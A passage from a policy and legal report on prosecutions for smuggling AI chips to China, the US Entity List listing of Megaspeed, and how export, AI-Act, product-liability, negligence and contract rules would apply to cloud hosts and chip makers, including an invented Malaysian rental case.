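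None of these three companies was selling AI chips. The recent AI-chip cases have mostly been criminal prosecutions of individuals and small firms. In October 2025 Haochun Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. The Justice Department, quoted in *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling* (Real America's Voice), said they and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s over about eight months. The scheme received more than $50 million in funding from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the company faced a fine of up to twice the gross gain.

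The sentence in another case was much lower than these maximums. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to illegally export AI chips to China, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026).

The largest case concerns about $2.5 billion of servers, widely believed to come from the American maker Super Micro. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and broker, has pleaded guilty to four conspiracy counts, including smuggling and violating export controls. According to the indictment, described in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, he helped set up dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection after the real ones had gone to China. Workers reportedly loosened the serial-number labels with hair dryers and moved them to the dummies. An auditor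 who only reads labels would have missed this, so switching the machines on and reading the numbers stored in the chips would be safer.

Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which denies knowing about the scheme and has cut ties with all three men. Its shareholders have sued it, claiming that it hid its dependence on illicit sales to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

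More cases are coming. In November the Justice and Commerce Departments counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced an indictment on 1 October over more than $300 million of servers. The defendant has yet to answer the charges in court. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that pending legislation could raise the fines further, while the government has slowed the training it offers companies on the rules.

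### Megaspeed

American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads the criminal investigation, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, and the authorities have disclosed no charges.

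On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips but, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, did not say that any diversion took place. The companies' suppliers now need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including spare parts and ordinary software, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. A listing is not legally a penalty and needs no court's approval, but it may harm a company that depends on American chips more than a conviction and a fine would.

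Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and assess its compliance, but has not disclosed how many it owns or which models they are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is also listed. Alibaba calls that listing "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips, as *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports.

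Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. Malaysia's trade ministry is examining whether Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix re-exported its servers. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the servers had left Malaysia.

The question for Nvidia is what it knew about its customer, Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has asked this publicly, and Nvidia has since set up an export control committee. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said his department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the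 case.

The reports about Megaspeed contain two allegations that may lead to different legal results. Shipping restricted chips to China without a licence has been illegal since 2022, but BIS and export lawyers disagree about whether the older rules covered renting them to Chinese companies from a data centre in Malaysia. If investigators find that the chips never left the data centre, prosecutors would have to rely on BIS's contested reading of the 2023 rule or on something other than the rental, such as false statements.

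Company accounts might have raised questions early on. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*. Fast growth is common in this industry and doesn't prove wrongdoing, but a supplier should check where the money comes from. In 2024 Apex lent money to Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as security. If Apex took the chips in place of repayment, that transfer would probably need an export licence too.

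### Why frontier AI laws fine the developer

The EU's AI Act and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois place their duties on the developer, so fines are for the developer's mistakes. The developer chooses the training data, can test the model, and decides whether to release it. A host can't tell from the outside whether the developer tested the model properly.

The fines also do little for victims. California's fines can reach $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue for them, and the money doesn't compensate people harmed by a model.

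A rule that makes only developers liable works badly when the developer is insolvent, anonymous or in a country that ignores foreign judgments. The host may then be the only company a court can reach. That is a serious argument for making hosts liable, but a host that had to pay for its customers' mistakes would want to inspect their work, charge them for the risk, or refuse small customers it didn't know. It seems more reasonable to hold a host liable for ignoring a credible warning than for everything its machines produce.

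### Suing a host or a chip maker

#### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a victim generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. Each of these is difficult to prove against a host that rented out chips for training. The training may have ended a year before an attack that used the model, and both the developer and the attacker made decisions in between. Courts are usually reluctant to hold one party liable for another's deliberate crime unless that party had some control over the criminal or a special reason to expect the crime.

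American case law is somewhat favourable to hosts. In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group's supporters use their platforms. Offering a general service and failing to keep terrorists off it was not enough to make the companies liable. The case was about a federal anti-terrorism law, so it doesn't decide ordinary negligence claims, but a cloud company would cite it.

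An export violation wouldn't by itself make a host liable for harm caused by a model. Courts give most weight to a broken rule when it was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm, and the export rules are meant to protect national security and foreign policy interests. But a host's customer checks could produce evidence against it. If its records show that staff suspected a customer of building hacking tools and took the contract anyway, the host could hardly argue that an attack with those tools was unforeseeable.

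A host is in a weaker position if the attack is still running on its machines. Suppose a hospital calls at 9 a.m. with proof that a rented cluster is attacking it, and the host leaves the cluster running until the evening. The hospital could point to a clear warning, a simple remedy and damage during the delay. Laws that protect hosts from liability for their users' content, such as Section 230 in the United States, might help the host, but legislators wrote them with posts and files in mind rather than AI agents.

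A negligence claim against a chip maker is harder still. The maker sold a general-purpose product, perhaps years earlier, and usually can't disconnect it. A compulsory operating licence for GPUs, like the one Representative Foster wants to propose, could make such a claim easier, because a maker able to switch off a chip would have to explain why it hadn't.

#### Contract

The victim of an attack normally has no contract with the host, so it can't sue for breach of contract. A customer can sue if, for example, the host wrongfully suspends its service or an outage destroys a training run, but cloud contracts commonly limit such claims to a sum based on the customer's fees.

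#### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Member states must apply it through national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. Under the directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

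The directive doesn't cover services as such, except for a "related service", which is a digital service without which a product can't perform one of its functions. The law firm Wolf Theiss says the directive affects digital service providers "to some extent".

Renting out chips for training probably falls outside the directive, because the finished model no longer needs those particular machines and the rental is therefore not a component of it. Hosting the finished model is a closer case, because a chatbot stops working when its cloud service does. The directive excludes internet access because the manufacturer doesn't control it, but a developer chooses its cloud company and connects the product to it. A court could therefore treat hosting as a related service, and the cloud company as the maker of a component.

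The host would be liable only if its service was defective and made the product defective. If poor separation between customers on a cloud service let an intruder alter a medical chatbot's instructions, and the chatbot then gave a patient dangerous advice, the patient might have a claim against the cloud company. A cloud service that ran reliably would not be defective just because the model it ran was dangerous.

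The same reasoning protects chip makers, because a chip that correctly performs the arithmetic for a hacking model has no defect. A chip is still clearly a product, and its maker would be liable if the chip caught fire in somebody's home or if a flaw in its built-in software let attackers take over a medical device.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. A company like Hugging Face could not claim the cost of repairing its systems, though it might sue for negligence.

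The rules on evidence may matter as much as the definition of a product. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant documents once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, if either is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons and the claimant shows that it is likely. A developer that can't produce its training and safety records could therefore lose a case it might otherwise have won.

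Research groups are mostly exempt from liability under the directive if they publish free and open-source software outside a commercial activity. They can lose the exemption if they ask for personal data in exchange for the software and use it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Apertus 1.5 came out too early for the directive to apply, but the project collects email addresses, which could end the exemption for the next version. A company that builds a free model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects, even if the researchers are not.

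#### American proposals

The United States has no comparable federal law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue in federal court. It targets developers and, in some cases, businesses that deploy their systems, so a company that only rents out machines would face little risk of liability under it. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked the new Congress for AI liability rules. Congress may therefore return in 2027 to the question of whether hosts should pay, whatever happens to the present bills.

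### A rented cluster in Malaysia

This invented case shows how the regimes apply together. In January 2027 an American server maker gets a licence to ship 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian cloud company, which says it will serve customers in Malaysia and Japan. In March the cloud company rents all of them to a Singapore firm for 180 days. The Singapore firm trains a general-purpose language model for its parent in Beijing, which sells access to it worldwide, including in the EU. A year later criminals use the model to break into a hospital in Lyon. The hospital spends millions on repairs, and a patient is seriously injured because her treatment is delayed.

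**Export law.** The cluster is above the limit in § 744.24, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) confirms that the rule covers transfers within a country, such as this change of use. The cloud company therefore needed a licence if it knew, or is presumed to have known, about the Beijing parent. It is unclear whether the maximum penalty for a rental depends on the rent or on the value of the chips. If BIS used the rent, which is $8.6 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the maximum would be $17.3 million. If it used the value of the chips, at perhaps $30,000 each, the maximum would be $60 million.

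The server maker probably did nothing wrong if it made proper checks and told BIS the truth. If the Singapore firm lied about its owner, it may have "caused" the cloud company's violation, or broken the rules itself by making false statements. BIS would find it hard to collect a penalty from Beijing, but it could put both firms on the Entity List.

Nobody needed a Malaysian export permit, because the chips have not moved. The government might have learned about the large customer through Malaysia's planned disclosure law, but that law would not have forbidden the rental.

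**AI law.** At 40% utilisation, the training took about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the EU's lower threshold but below all the other thresholds. The provider, presumably the Beijing parent, therefore has to document the model and meet the other basic duties, but doesn't have to assess systemic risk. The attack alone doesn't prove that the provider broke any of these duties. The American frontier laws don't apply, and neither the server maker nor the cloud company has any duties under the AI Act.

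**Compensation.** The criminals are liable if they can be found. The patient could sue the Beijing parent under the new product liability directive, but she would have to show that a model is defective because criminals can use it for hacking, and no court has ruled on that. She may have a better claim against the maker of the hospital's software if the software reached the market after the directive took effect. If the attackers exploited a flaw that made the software less safe than the public may expect, the maker can't reduce its liability by blaming them. The hospital can't claim under the directive, so it would have to rely on negligence or its contract with the software maker.

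| | Server maker | Malaysian cloud company | Singapore firm and Beijing parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export law | liable if it ignored signs of the real use | liable if it knew or is presumed to have known | liable for false statements or for causing a violation, but hard to reach |
| Malaysian law | no breach | no breach | no breach |
| EU AI Act | no duties | no duties | basic duties of a general-purpose provider |
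| EU product liability | no, since the chips work properly | probably not, since it only rented capacity for training | possible claim by the patient |
| Negligence | very unlikely | unlikely, unless it ignored a warning | possible, but hard to prove and enforce |

The cloud company could therefore face a penalty of tens of millions of dollars for renting out the chips and owe the patient nothing. If it also ran the finished model during the attack and ignored a warning from the hospital, the negligence claim would become serious.

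### How contracts shift the risk

A contract can't remove the cloud company's duty to BIS, but it can give the company the information it needs, let it stop service in time, and help it recover its losses from the customer.

**Warranties on ownership and use.** The customer names its ultimate parent and any owners in Country Group D:5 or Macau, and states what it will use the chips for. It also promises to report changes, preferably before they take effect, because a change of owner during the contract can create a new need for a licence. If the customer may resell capacity, it has to obtain the same promises from its own customers. If a warranty is false, the host has a claim for damages. The warranty also helps the host show that it asked about ownership and use, but it won't help much if the host had good reason to disbelieve the answer.

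**Audit.** The host needs the right to check these statements, for example against company registers, lists of end users and login records. A customer with confidential research may prefer an independent auditor who tells the host only whether the customer has kept to the contract. A vendor that sells to the host will want similar rights, including access to the chips themselves. Both should keep the records for at least five years, the usual period under the EAR.

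The contract should list the grounds for suspending a customer's service, such as an order from an authority, a credible report of an attack, or an unexplained change of ownership. It should also protect the host from damages if the host suspends service in good faith and turns out to be wrong. Customers will reasonably ask for notice first, except when an attack is under way.

An indemnity is the customer's promise to pay the host's losses if the customer breaks the rules or somebody sues over the customer's model. Courts may refuse to enforce one for a criminal fine or for the host's own deliberate breach. An indemnity also doesn't limit victims' claims. Reed Smith notes that companies can't exclude or limit their liability for defective software under the new EU directive, so an injured person can still sue whichever company is liable. That company then has to recover the money from its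 partner. Some public universities can't lawfully promise to cover another party's losses without limit.

An indemnity also protects the host only if the company that gave it can pay. The Singapore firm in the example might own little more than its rental contract, so the host should ask for a deposit, insurance or a guarantee from the ultimate parent company. A guarantee would also require the customer to disclose who that parent is.
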